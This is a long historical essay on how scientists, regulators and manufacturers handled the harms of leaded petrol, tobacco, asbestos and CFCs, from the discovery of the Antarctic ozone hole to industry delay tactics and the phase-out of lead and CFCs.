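The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone since 1957 at Halley, a research station on a floating ice shelf at 76 degrees south. Observers used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares ultraviolet sunlight at two wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. A bigger difference means more ozone overhead. They recorded ozone in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure.

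Jonathan Shanklin recalls in *Reflections on the ozone hole* (2010) that nobody had set up this work to look for long-term change. He joined the survey in 1977, and one of his first jobs was to check a backlog of handwritten readings. For an open day, he decided to reassure visitors worried about Concorde and spray cans by showing that ozone had not changed since the previous decade. He says in his account for the National Library of Scotland's *Back to the future* that he expected the same figures but found that they had changed. His boss, Joe Farman, thought it might have been one odd year. Shanklin kept working through the backlog, then went to Halley to install a new instrument and compare it with the old one.

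*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, May 1985) reported that average October ozone at a British station in Antarctica had fallen from around 300 Dobson units until the early 1970s to about 200 by 1984, a loss of roughly a third. Ozone changed much less at other times of year. It had also declined, though by less, at a second British station about 1,800 kilometres away on the Argentine Islands. The models had predicted only small changes for at least another decade.

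The survey had a record from before most of the exposure, which nobody studying lead in city children had. It compared four recent seasons with the average and extremes of 16 seasons up to 1973, when the stratosphere contained much less chlorine. This baseline existed because observers had kept taking readings for years without a pressing reason to. The loss the survey found was also only the beginning. Mégie estimates that the changes seen in the mid-1980s reflected emissions from before 1970, which were less than a quarter of everything released by the mid-1980s.

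### What the satellite software did

According to many textbooks, NASA's computers had been discarding the low readings for years, and NASA found the hole only after the British paper prompted it to look again. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing this from colleagues, but none of them could give him a source, so he asked NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) printed the reply from Richard McPeters, who ran the agency's ozone processing team.

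McPeters wrote that the software deleted no readings and only marked those below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong. The satellite took 50 million readings a year, some bound to be faulty, and nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. The team processed the October 1983 data in the summer of 1984 and saw a sudden jump in marked readings. They compared these with readings from the South Pole, the only Antarctic station whose data they then had, which showed a normal 300 units. The operators there had used the wrong wavelengths, and they withdrew the figures in 1986.

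Halley's readings would have agreed with the satellite's, but the British did not send them to the international archive. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had found low ozone at the Syowa station and described it at a conference in 1984, where few people took notice. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops centre, which worked with balloons and rockets, to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone there told the satellite team. By December 1984 the team had good readings from the South Pole that matched its own, and it submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August, but Farman's paper appeared before the conference took place.

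Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but the conference summary exists. Gavin Schmidt, who also works for NASA, had often told the popular version himself but gave it up after reading the documents. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he blames poor communication between groups. Farman was less forgiving. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Schmidt's article, he said that about 70 per cent of that October's data carried a warning mark and that nobody had been told. The team did notice the loss, but late, because processing ran about nine months behind. The popular story is also partly true. The software estimated ozone by matching each reading to one of 21 standard profiles, none of which contained less than 200 units, so it could not give a reliable figure for a loss larger than any that scientists had already seen.

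### Clouds that the models left out

The 1974 mechanism could not explain the ozone loss over Halley. Most of the loss was in the lower stratosphere, which has few of the free oxygen atoms the cycle needs to get past ClO. Chlorine there should also have been stored mostly as HCl and chlorine nitrate. Farman and colleagues correctly blamed chlorine and the extreme cold, but they wrongly thought the cold worked by altering the balance between two nitrogen oxides.

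In 1986 Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, looked at the gap that Molina and Rowland had left. In the Antarctic winter, winds circling the continent isolate the air above it, and the temperature in the stratosphere drops below about −78°C. Thin clouds of ice and nitric acid form, called polar stratospheric clouds. On the surface of their particles the two storage compounds react with each other:

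HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When sunlight returns in spring, it easily splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂). The nitric acid stays in the cloud particles, so little nitrogen dioxide is left to convert the chlorine back into unreactive compounds.

That freed the chlorine but did not solve the shortage of loose oxygen atoms. Luisa Molina and Mario Molina supplied the missing step in 1987. When there is a lot of ClO, two ClO molecules can join together, and sunlight then breaks the pair up into two chlorine atoms and an oxygen molecule:

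ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

2 (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

Net result: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

The first step needs two ClO molecules, so doubling the ClO concentration makes that step four times as fast. Damage can therefore stay small for years and then increase rapidly. Mégie puts the natural level of chlorine in the stratosphere at 0.55 parts per billion and the critical level at about 2, which chlorine reached around 1980. A model with only the 1974 reactions would not have shown anything special about that level.

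In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* (1990), Farman wrote that an end to the problem was in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought it was also lucky that manufacturers had not based the same products on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently and doesn't need the clouds. If they had, he said, there could have been an ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, before anyone knew how to look for it.

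### The flights of 1987

Scientists proposed two explanations other than chlorine. Some thought that air with little ozone was rising from below. Bowman (1986) argued from satellite data that changes in the circulation had contributed, and noted that ozone had also fallen in the northern spring. Farman objected that the winds and temperatures over Halley had not changed while ozone fell. Others suspected that solar activity was producing nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which could sink and destroy ozone. All three theories predicted less ozone, so scientists could not choose between them by measuring ozone alone.

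The competing explanations for the ozone hole differed on what else should be in the air. In August and September 1987, NASA flew instruments into the hole from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. One of the aircraft, the ER-2, was a research version of the U-2 spy plane and could reach an altitude of about 18 kilometres.

| Explanation | Expected inside the hole | Found in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Air rising from below | More nitrous oxide, which is plentiful lower down | Less nitrous oxide, so the air had sunk |
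| Solar activity | More nitrogen oxides | Far less |
| Chlorine freed on clouds | A great deal of ClO and little nitrogen oxide | ClO at over a hundred times its usual level for that height |

James Anderson of Harvard had built the instrument that measured ClO. On 23 August, when the sun was just beginning to return, the plane crossed into air full of ClO, but the ozone there was still nearly normal. By 16 September, ozone dropped steeply where ClO rose, and even small changes in one matched changes in the other. Together, the two flights showed that the chlorine came before the ozone loss. The measured amount of ClO was also large enough to account for most of the rate of ozone loss. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, before the results were released.

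Bowman's emphasis on circulation was partly right, since the clouds form only because the polar winds keep the air so cold and isolated. The Arctic also loses less ozone for this reason, as its winters are usually milder and less settled. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. It also found small losses over the populated northern latitudes, where the original models had predicted the damage.

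### Evidence that the layer is recovering

Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked around 2000, but showing that ozone was recovering took much longer because the weather changes the size of the ozone hole from year to year. An unusually warm polar stratosphere made the 2019 hole the smallest in decades, and the next three were large and lasted a long time. Anyone who compared only those years would have concluded that the treaty was failing.

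In 2016 Susan Solomon, who had proposed the cloud reactions, and her colleagues reported the first clear signs of healing: the September hole had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000. In 2025 Peidong Wang, Solomon and others tested whether the fall in CFCs was the reason. They used computer models to work out how much ozone should rise at each height and in each month as chlorine fell, and how much of that pattern natural variation could produce by chance. Weather is much less likely to produce such a pattern than to produce a change in one number. They then looked for the pattern in satellite measurements from 2005 onwards. By 2018 the match was strong enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the recovery came mainly from the reduction in ozone-depleting chemicals.

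Forecasters in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, if countries keep to the treaty. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for a long time, as Molina and Rowland calculated in 1974. CFC-12 lasts about 100 years on average, so more than a third of what was released in 1987, the year the treaty was signed, will still be in the air in 2087.

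## How producers delayed recognition

The makers of all four products disputed evidence that their products were harmful. They demanded proof of harm before they would stop selling, paid for research, encouraged doubt, held back results and made trouble for critics. Some of these methods worked far better than others, and officials and scientists also lost years for reasons unrelated to industry.

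### Proof of harm or proof of safety

In a speech to safety engineers on 21 April 1925, Yandell Henderson called leaded petrol probably the greatest public health question Americans had ever faced. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes him as saying the question was whether the government would follow expert advice or put profit before everything else.

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming told the Washington conference on 20 May that no federal law let his Public Health Service stop the sale of a harmful substance. It could investigate and inform the public, but only states and cities could restrict sales. The Service had also lacked the money to test the lead additive, so the Bureau of Mines, a government research agency, had done the tests and General Motors had paid for them. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey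 had set up to sell the additive, had recently suspended sales voluntarily.

Frank Howard, speaking for the company, argued that health officials had a simple task because they only had to ask whether the fuel was a hazard, while his company also had to consider the country's oil supply. He said that three cubic centimetres of the additive, an "apparent gift of God," would make a gallon of petrol go perhaps 50 per cent further, and that it would be a blunder to give that up out of fear. He wanted only proof to stop the development, saying, "It must be not fears but facts that we must be guided by."

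Howard believed most of the facts supported him, since more than two years of sales had produced no known injury to the public. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau had already pointed out why this was weak evidence. About 20,000 filling stations sold the fuel, but she had heard of medical examinations of only 30 people who handled it.

David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's school of public health, accepted that factories could make the additive with reasonable safety if managers watched constantly. He doubted that garages could be made as safe. Warnings had done little to protect house painters, who also worked with lead unsupervised. He said the evidence clearly showed a hazard, but he was not prepared to say how severe it was. He thought only long and careful study could justify carrying on. On that view the fuel's makers had to show that it was safe, and Howard had no answer to the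 point that nobody had yet tried to show this.

Alice Hamilton, Harvard's professor of industrial medicine, asked the chemists to find a substitute for tetraethyl lead. During the First World War, a solvent used to coat aircraft fabric had poisoned about 92 British workers and killed 12. The British had found a substitute by 1917, even though they desperately needed planes. By May 1925, tetraethyl lead had killed about as many Americans in peacetime.

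If a substitute existed, the country did not have to choose between the additive and wasting oil. Thomas Midgley had himself promoted alcohol. In October 1921 he drove to an engineers' meeting in a car that ran on petrol with 30 per cent alcohol, and he praised alcohol for burning cleanly without knock. In April 1925, with money now invested in lead, he and his superior Charles Kettering said that no other known material would do the job. Kovarik tells this story in a panel of Needleman and Gee's chapter, and adds that Midgley objected in 1921 that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. The delegates could have weighed that cost against the risk of lead, but they spent only a day on the subject and hardly discussed alternatives.

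The conference argued mainly over whether sales should stop while a committee studied the hazard. New York State's health commissioner, Matthias Nicoll, moved that the committee should report by January and that sales should stop until then. A Pennsylvania official wanted to remove the ban on sales because the committee would need to examine people using the fuel. Haven Emerson of Columbia University replied that the committee could get petrol for its tests without the whole country buying it. Howard said the company was inclined to agree that sales should stop, but he objected "most strenuously" to the conference telling it to stop them.

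According to the US Public Health Service's record, the delegates then voted unanimously for a softer version, which called the company's own decision to suspend sales temporarily a wise one. They also accepted Burnham's demands that public money pay for the investigation and that the committee report to another public conference where workers had a voice.

The company therefore remained free to resume sales, and it did so after the committee reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. Edsall sat on that committee and signed its report, although he had said the previous May that only prolonged study could show the fuel to be safe. Seven months of work could not have met that standard, but it was enough to meet Howard's, which required only that no one had proved harm. The committee did want rules for handling the fuel, but each state could adopt or ignore those in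 *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*.

### Paying for nearly all the research

General Motors had attached conditions to its money for the Bureau of Mines. The bureau had to send drafts to the Ethyl company for "comments, criticism and approval", and to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters. The bureau published its reassuring results the day after the fifth worker from the Bayway plant died. Edsall and other critics thought it had tested too few animals for too short a time. Before the conference, The World, a New York newspaper, reported that critics also suspected outside influence over the tests.

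When the Public Health Service did not continue its study after 1926, the industry took over the research. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors gave an initial $130,000 to set up the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati, which Robert Kehoe ran. Kehoe also became an officer of General Motors and a consultant to DuPont. He had worked closely with the industry from the start. A list of papers filed with the Committee upon the Medical Aspects of Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning's *Progress Report No. VI* (1925) records that he prepared the Ethyl company's letter to the May conference. The official attendance list gave only his medical college as his affiliation, although he spoke in the industry part of the programme.

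This arrangement can delay recognition even if nobody falsifies anything. Kehoe reported the lead he found in his controls, but he studied mostly adult men and looked for classical poisoning. For forty years nobody else had the money to ask different questions. There were good reasons to ask about children. An Australian doctor had connected lead paint with ten poisoned children in 1892, and in 1943 the American doctor Randolph Byers described lasting behaviour problems in children who had supposedly recovered from lead poisoning.

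Government agencies came to rely on the industry's conclusions. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop disparaging Ethyl petrol, which the commission called entirely safe for motorists and the public. Kehoe told a Senate committee in 1966 that he had had more responsibility for developing information on the subject than anyone else in the country. Clair Patterson told the same committee that health agencies betrayed their duty when they worked with the lead industry to decide whether lead was dangerous.

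Significant federal funding for research on lead in children began in 1970, and Herbert Needleman published his study of milk teeth nine years later. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, by officials who wrote the first American health rule on leaded petrol, lists independent, publicly funded research among its main lessons. The officials were defending their own rule, but the timing of the funding and the study supports their view.

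### The tobacco companies' campaign

Universities and public bodies in several countries were already researching smoking, so tobacco companies could not take over the research and instead tried to make its results look unsettled. In December 1953 Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported that cigarette tar caused skin cancer in mice. That month the heads of most of the big American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired John Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* explains that Hill advised the companies to fund science rather than avoid it, because research could prolong doubt.

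On 4 January 1954 the companies ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They said that they believed their products were not harmful to health, and that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. They promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. Clarence Little, a well-known geneticist who had once run the main American cancer charity, became its scientific director. His deputy, Robert Hockett, came from a similar body that the sugar industry had founded in 1943, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

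A reasonable person could have signed much of this statement in January 1954, when Doll and Hill had not yet published any results from their study of British doctors and some eminent statisticians still had objections. But the companies kept repeating it for decades, while their own people were coming to a different view. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories, including the companies' own, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

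The tobacco companies' research committee mostly paid for general work on cancer and other diseases, and seldom tested whether cigarettes caused them. Much of this was sound science by respectable people. It allowed the companies to say that they were looking for the truth and that more research was needed, which they could say however much was already known.

In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo about a proposed advertising campaign that "doubt is our product", because it was the best way to compete with what the public already believed. He presented the controversy as a way to get across the "real facts" about smoking, although people often read the memo as a confession that the company knew its cigarettes were deadly. He was aiming at the general public, who by then mostly thought that cigarettes were harmful.

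Tobacco companies began trying to discredit studies linking smoking to cancer almost as soon as the first good ones appeared in 1950, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*. By the 1970s they were also secretly paying social scientists and others to write about the benefits of smoking and to question its costs to society, according to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*. The National Cancer Institute, a government research body, asked tobacco companies to help plan its search for a less harmful cigarette because it assumed they would want to sell one.

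Leaks and lawsuits eventually revealed what the tobacco companies had known. Researchers published the first studies of leaked internal papers in 1995, and the companies released millions more pages under their 1998 settlement with most American states. Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer had written in 1963 that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

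The US government sued the main tobacco companies in 1999. In August 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had broken racketeering law by conspiring for about fifty years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. An appeal court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. Because this was a civil case, the government had to show only that its account was more likely than not, but much of its evidence came from the companies' own files. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* draws on similar documents and also concludes that the industry knew its products were addictive and caused cancer.

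### Results that asbestos companies kept back

Asbestos companies could sometimes stop a result from being published. In 1936 a group of American firms led by Johns-Manville began paying for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. Their agreement let the firms decide what the laboratory published. In the early 1940s its director, Leroy Gardner, found an unexpected number of lung tumours in mice that had breathed asbestos. He wanted to do better experiments before drawing conclusions, but he died in 1946. When his colleagues published the work in 1951, they left out the tumours, as the sponsors wished. Gee and Greenberg note that the industry held two unpublished American reports of extra lung cancers in mice.

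Doctors identified mesothelioma and other lung cancers among Canadian miners of white asbestos in the late 1940s, about ten years before J. C. Wagner published his South African cases. According to Tweedale and McCulloch's history, *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes*, the Canadian industry suppressed the evidence. The history relies heavily on company papers from American lawsuits, and lawyers chose which papers to look for. Tweedale and McCulloch also disclose that McCulloch had worked as a consultant for lawyers suing an asbestos company. But companies' internal minutes and letters are still some of the best evidence of what they thought.

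Turner Brothers had less success in 1955, when its directors tried to stop Richard Doll from publishing his study of their workers. They had given him the records, but he worked for the Medical Research Council and did not need their permission, whereas the Saranac scientists had signed away their right to publish. The British findings were also harder to hide because the government's chief inspector of factories had already reported in 1949 that many people who died with asbestosis also had lung cancer.

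After experts accepted in 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, companies could no longer suppress the link and tried to shift the blame to blue asbestos. In 1968 the British producer Turner & Newall, which used white asbestos in its products, assured a worried customer that white asbestos had not been implicated in the same way. By 1972 the Quebec mine owners' association had spent over two million dollars on research. It presented white asbestos as safe with proper precautions, but privately accepted that all three types were "in the same boat".

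The claim was effective because blue asbestos is more likely than white asbestos to cause mesothelioma. But white asbestos also causes scarring and lung cancer, and it often contains small amounts of the other kinds. In 1976 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, concluded that every type caused both cancers and that it could not name a safe level. That year, British asbestos companies told a government inquiry that they could keep using white and brown asbestos safely below certain limits. Tweedale and McCulloch think agreement on white asbestos was slow partly because the science was difficult and partly because of politics and money.

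### Reprisals against scientists

Henderson turned down invitations from General Motors and the Bureau of Mines to study tetraethyl lead because he wanted an unbiased investigation. Soon afterwards, the bureau and Standard Oil ended their contracts with him.

Clair Patterson published a paper on natural lead levels in 1965. He later said that visitors from Ethyl then tried to buy him with research money that would produce results to suit them. He refused. The Public Health Service then let a long-standing contract with him lapse, the American Petroleum Institute cancelled another, and some Caltech trustees asked the head of his department to dismiss him. Funders drop scientists for many reasons, and the account of the visit is Patterson's own, but these events were probably connected. He kept his job and continued measuring lead.

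According to Tweedale and McCulloch, the American asbestos companies' trade association planned in 1973 to smear Irving Selikoff, then promote white asbestos and discredit the other types. Another industry representative called him a "disturbing sore thumb". But by then, other scientists had accepted his main findings for nine years.

Needleman's case is less clear. Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, the psychologists who accused him of misconduct in 1991, had served as expert witnesses for companies that the government was suing over lead pollution in Utah. Needleman was due to testify for the government. But a witness paid by a company can still be right, and the investigators who cleared Needleman did find errors in his paper. The inquiries took up much of his time, but they came too late to delay recognition in the United States.

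These four men were unusually stubborn, and three of them had secure university posts. Nobody knows how many others saw what happened to them and chose another subject, so reprisals probably worked better than the records show.

### Why DuPont gave up CFCs

DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, disputed the ozone theory for more than ten years. In a 1975 newspaper advertisement, it promised to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. In September 1986 it supported international limits on the growth of CFCs. Three senators wanted the company to keep its promise, but on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told them that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

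Scientific evidence most clearly explains the timing of DuPont's last step. On 15 March, between Heckert's letter and the announcement, the international scientific panel concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole. Nothing else important about DuPont's business changed in those three weeks. Evidence explains the 1986 step less well, because scientists had not yet established what caused the hole. That year, however, emissions were growing again and American officials were threatening to act alone, whereas a treaty would at least bind DuPont's foreign competitors too.

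Others point to CFC substitutes. DuPont had cut back its search for them around 1981, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if governments created a market for them. Customers would not pay several times as much for a new refrigerant while the old one was cheap and legal. DuPont therefore had no finished substitute to protect, but it had good reason to want regulation if it was going to develop one.

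James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont saw a commercial advantage in this. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of its sales and had become a poor business, and the company was well placed to sell their replacements. This helps explain why DuPont could afford to change its position, but not why Heckert refused on 4 March, when the advantage was just as large.

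DuPont also made lead additives, and it resisted replacing them. Needleman recalls asking a DuPont employee over dinner why its excellent chemists had not found a safer additive. The man said that company economists expected petrol consumption to level off, so spending a hundred million dollars on research would not be profitable. Needleman concluded that the debate about children's health was a "shadow play". This is one man's memory of a conversation after a good deal of wine, but DuPont did go to court to keep lead in petrol. The company's honesty does not easily explain why it treated lead and CFCs differently. The reason may be that replacing CFCs offered it new sales and replacing lead did not.

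The makers of CFCs had also paid for research since 1972, two years before anyone warned of harm. Much of this money went to university scientists who published what they found. No industry-funded scientist dominated the research as Kehoe had for leaded fuel, and when the companies disputed the theory, many chemists outside the industry could check it.

### How much of the delay producers caused

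The tobacco industry resisted harder than any of the others, but experts were not slowest to accept the harm from cigarettes, which they did 14 years after the first large studies. Resistance alone therefore did not decide how long recognition took. The British doctors' study and its American counterparts were too large and too independent for a public relations firm to discredit. The industry's campaign probably delayed the public and Congress more than it delayed experts. In a 1958 Gallup survey, 44 per cent of Americans thought that smoking caused cancer, and by 1968 the figure was 78 per cent. Most of the public was convinced within a few years of the Surgeon General's 1964 report, while the campaign was still at full strength. The campaign had a more lasting effect on the law and on smokers who wanted a reason to keep smoking.

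Producers seem to have delayed recognition most with leaded petrol. Congress and the Public Health Service contributed to that delay, since they could have paid for a longer study at any point in the forty years after Leake's. Independent scientists in the 1930s would have lacked Patterson's clean laboratory, but they could have given intelligence tests to the many children who lived on busy streets. They might have raised the alarm twenty years earlier, though this is a guess.

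British officials ignored or failed to follow up warnings about asbestos from 1898 until the late 1920s, without any known pressure from companies. The 1931 rules led to only two prosecutions in 37 years. If the suppressed evidence on mice and miners had been published, the cancers might have been recognized about ten years earlier. Most of the delay over CFCs came before anyone had warned of harm, when producers had nothing to resist, and scientists later lost time because of a gap in their own models.

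Some firms knew of a harm and denied it, while others did not know because they had not looked, which can also be a fault.

| Product | What its makers knew | What they could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | By 1924, that the additive killed workers; no data on the effects of exhaust in city streets | Lead in street dust, and in children living near traffic |
| Asbestos | By the 1950s, of cancers in mice, miners and factory workers | Deaths among former employees and among insulators |
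| CFCs | Nothing of the harm before 1974; after that, the same published science as everyone else | Where the gases went once people had used them |
| Cigarettes | By about 1958, that most scientists they consulted accepted the link with cancer | Little that outside scientists were not already checking |

Tobacco and asbestos companies clearly knew of the harm. The lead companies are mostly at fault for not looking for it. General Motors could not have hidden that a small amount of lead could lower a child's intelligence, because nobody knew this in 1923. But the company did know that it had no evidence the fuel was safe. When the Surgeon General asked in 1922 about the danger to the public, Midgley replied that General Motors had given the question very serious consideration, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have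 too little lead in it to detect. The fuel went on sale the following February. At the 1925 conference, Emery Hayhurst, who had sent Midgley a questionnaire, said that company researchers had investigated both acute and chronic poisoning for a considerable time before sales began.

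## Why exposure continued after the harm was recognized

Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but British imports of it did not peak until 1973. Denial by producers explains some of that delay, and the difficulty of giving up a product already in wide use explains much of the rest. Sometimes there is no good substitute, or only a more expensive one. Companies may have invested in plants that can make nothing else. Users may depend on the product, sometimes physically. Products already sold, such as cars built for leaded fuel or boilers wrapped in asbestos, can last for decades.

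David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time people can see the consequences, "control has become costly and slow". This is called the Collingridge dilemma. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, late control meets resistance from groups that have grown up around the technology and want it to continue.

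Collingridge thought people could reduce the dilemma by choosing technologies that are cheap to correct, with low fixed costs and small units, and by keeping several options open. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that most scholars who cite the dilemma ignore this advice. They also describe his concern that a few experts can dominate a field, a problem they call the "Kehoe" problem after Robert Kehoe, the industry's authority on lead.

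The first half of the dilemma fits CFCs well, because nobody in 1930 could have known what they would do to ozone. It fits leaded fuel badly, because William Mansfield Clark warned of the danger before the fuel went on sale. Officials who had that warning did not need proof. Giving up a product is worthwhile on average if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the product is harmful, H is the harm that stopping would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping, including the benefits people lose. In an invented example, a product would do 50 billion dollars' worth of harm. Giving it up in its second year would cost 1 billion dollars, and giving it up after forty years would cost 20 billion. In the second year, stopping pays if the chance of harm is above 2 per cent. After forty years the chance has to be above 40 per cent, and really higher still, because stopping can no longer prevent the harm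 that past exposure has committed.

Weak evidence can therefore be enough to justify stopping a product while it is new. But many harmless products also attract warnings. At a threshold of 2 per cent, officials could stop up to 49 harmless products for every harmful one and still break even, though the makers of those 49 could fairly complain. A good substitute makes the decision much easier because it lowers C.

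### Alcohol blends and the catalytic converter

Alcohol was a good substitute for leaded petrol from the start. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) shows from company papers that General Motors researchers had studied alcohol since 1916 as one of the best ways to stop engine knock. According to a US Commerce Department report printed a week before the 1925 Washington conference, some two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol.

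Three grams of tetraethyl lead, which cost about a penny, did about as much for a gallon of petrol as a pint and a half of alcohol, according to the online history *ETHYL: The 1920s conflict over leaded gasoline & alternative fuels*. The price of the alcohol was disputed. The Ford Motor Company told a member of the government's lead committee that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make, or 2 to 4 cents for a pint and a half. Thomas Midgley quoted two dollars a gallon for alcohol from farm waste, or 38 cents for the same amount. The alcohol would also have replaced nearly a fifth of the petrol, so the real difference in cost was smaller at either price. Lead also offered its makers more profit. In 1923 Midgley expected to capture a fifth of the market and earn three cents a gallon, or about 36 million dollars a year.

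Once most American petrol contained lead, alcohol struggled to return as a fuel ingredient. In the 1930s about 2,000 service stations sold an alcohol blend called Agrol at the same price as leaded petrol, but it cost dealers and wholesalers an extra penny a gallon to handle, and the plant that made it had closed by 1939. Until it lost an antitrust case in the Supreme Court in 1940, the Ethyl company refused to let dealers distribute its additive if they cut prices or used alcohol in other fuels. British drivers could buy alcohol blends until the 1960s, so engines did not require lead.

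The United States stopped relying on leaded gasoline because of a device meant to remove other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut exhaust gases sharply, and they planned to do so with the catalytic converter, which passes the exhaust over platinum. Lead coats the platinum and stops it working. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer had a financial stake in lead, and it needed converters to keep selling cars. In 1970 it announced that lead would have to be removed from gasoline.

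Medical officers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still wanted a separate rule based on health, because they feared that lead would return if somebody invented a converter that could tolerate it. The rule of December 1973 required refiners to reduce the lead in their petrol to an average of half a gram per gallon within five years. The oil crisis had just begun, and the industry bought a full-page newspaper advertisement claiming that the change would waste a million barrels of oil a day, or about 6 per cent of US consumption. The EPA's estimate was 30,000 barrels a day, or about 0.2 per cent.

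Ethyl and DuPont sued to overturn the rule, arguing that lead in the air had not poisoned anyone. A panel of appeal judges threw the rule out as arbitrary, but in March 1976 the full court reversed that decision by five votes to four, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The law let the agency control additives that "will endanger" public health, and the majority decided that this meant a risk of harm, so the agency could act without proof of injury. Regulation under such a law, they wrote, "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". They also let the agency consider lead from petrol together with lead from food, paint and water, which mattered because lead from petrol alone would seldom have poisoned anyone.

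The court sided with Yandell Henderson on the question debated in 1925. According to Kovarik, none of the lawyers knew that public health experts had argued it before. He says leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, but Needleman and Gee put the end in 1995. In 1986 the EPA cut the limit to a tenth of a gram of lead per gallon. Refiners still supplied some leaded fuel for older cars before a complete ban for road vehicles took effect at the start of 1996.

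European governments moved at different speeds. Germany cut the limit on lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and to 0.15 in 1976. Britain, which had Europe's largest lead additive plant, planned a slower cut in 1971 and then postponed it. In 1981 the British health and environment ministries wanted lead-free petrol but lost to the transport and energy ministries and the Treasury. A public campaign and an approaching election changed the government's mind two years later. By then Germany wanted catalytic converters to protect its dying forests, so it supported the British proposal for a European rule. From 1986 German tax made unleaded petrol cheaper than leaded, and by 1995 unleaded had over 80 per cent of the German market, compared with under 30 per cent in France.

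People predicted substantial costs for the German economy, but the actual costs seem to have been insignificant. Collingridge's word "costly" can therefore mislead, because the people who estimate the cost of a change are often the ones who would have to pay it.

Sales of leaded petrol continued longest in poorer countries. In 2010 Innospec, which made the lead additive in north-west England, pleaded guilty to charges that included bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, nearly 48 years after the first American rule limiting lead in petrol.

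### Spray cans before refrigerators

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland called for a boycott of CFC spray cans when they published their warning in 1974. Many people in North America and Scandinavia joined it, and Andersen and colleagues report that companies introduced replacements before governments restricted sales. Manufacturers could use butane or propane as the propellant, or fit a hand pump, and customers hardly noticed the difference.

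CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators than in aerosols. A refrigerant has to boil at the right temperature and should not catch fire in a kitchen, and existing machines worked only with the gas they were built for. Producers also made up for lost aerosol sales by promoting CFCs for new uses, such as cleaning electronic and aircraft parts, so banning one use did not stop new customers from becoming dependent on CFCs for others.

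The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covered all the main uses but was weak at first. Molina and Rowland had expected CFCs in the air to reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 level if production stayed the same. Cutting production in half would still have let them reach 5 to 15 times that level. But governments had agreed to review the science and the substitutes at least every four years, and they could speed up the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. They soon did:

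| Agreement | Limit on CFC production in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 |

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund to help factories in poorer ones convert. Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

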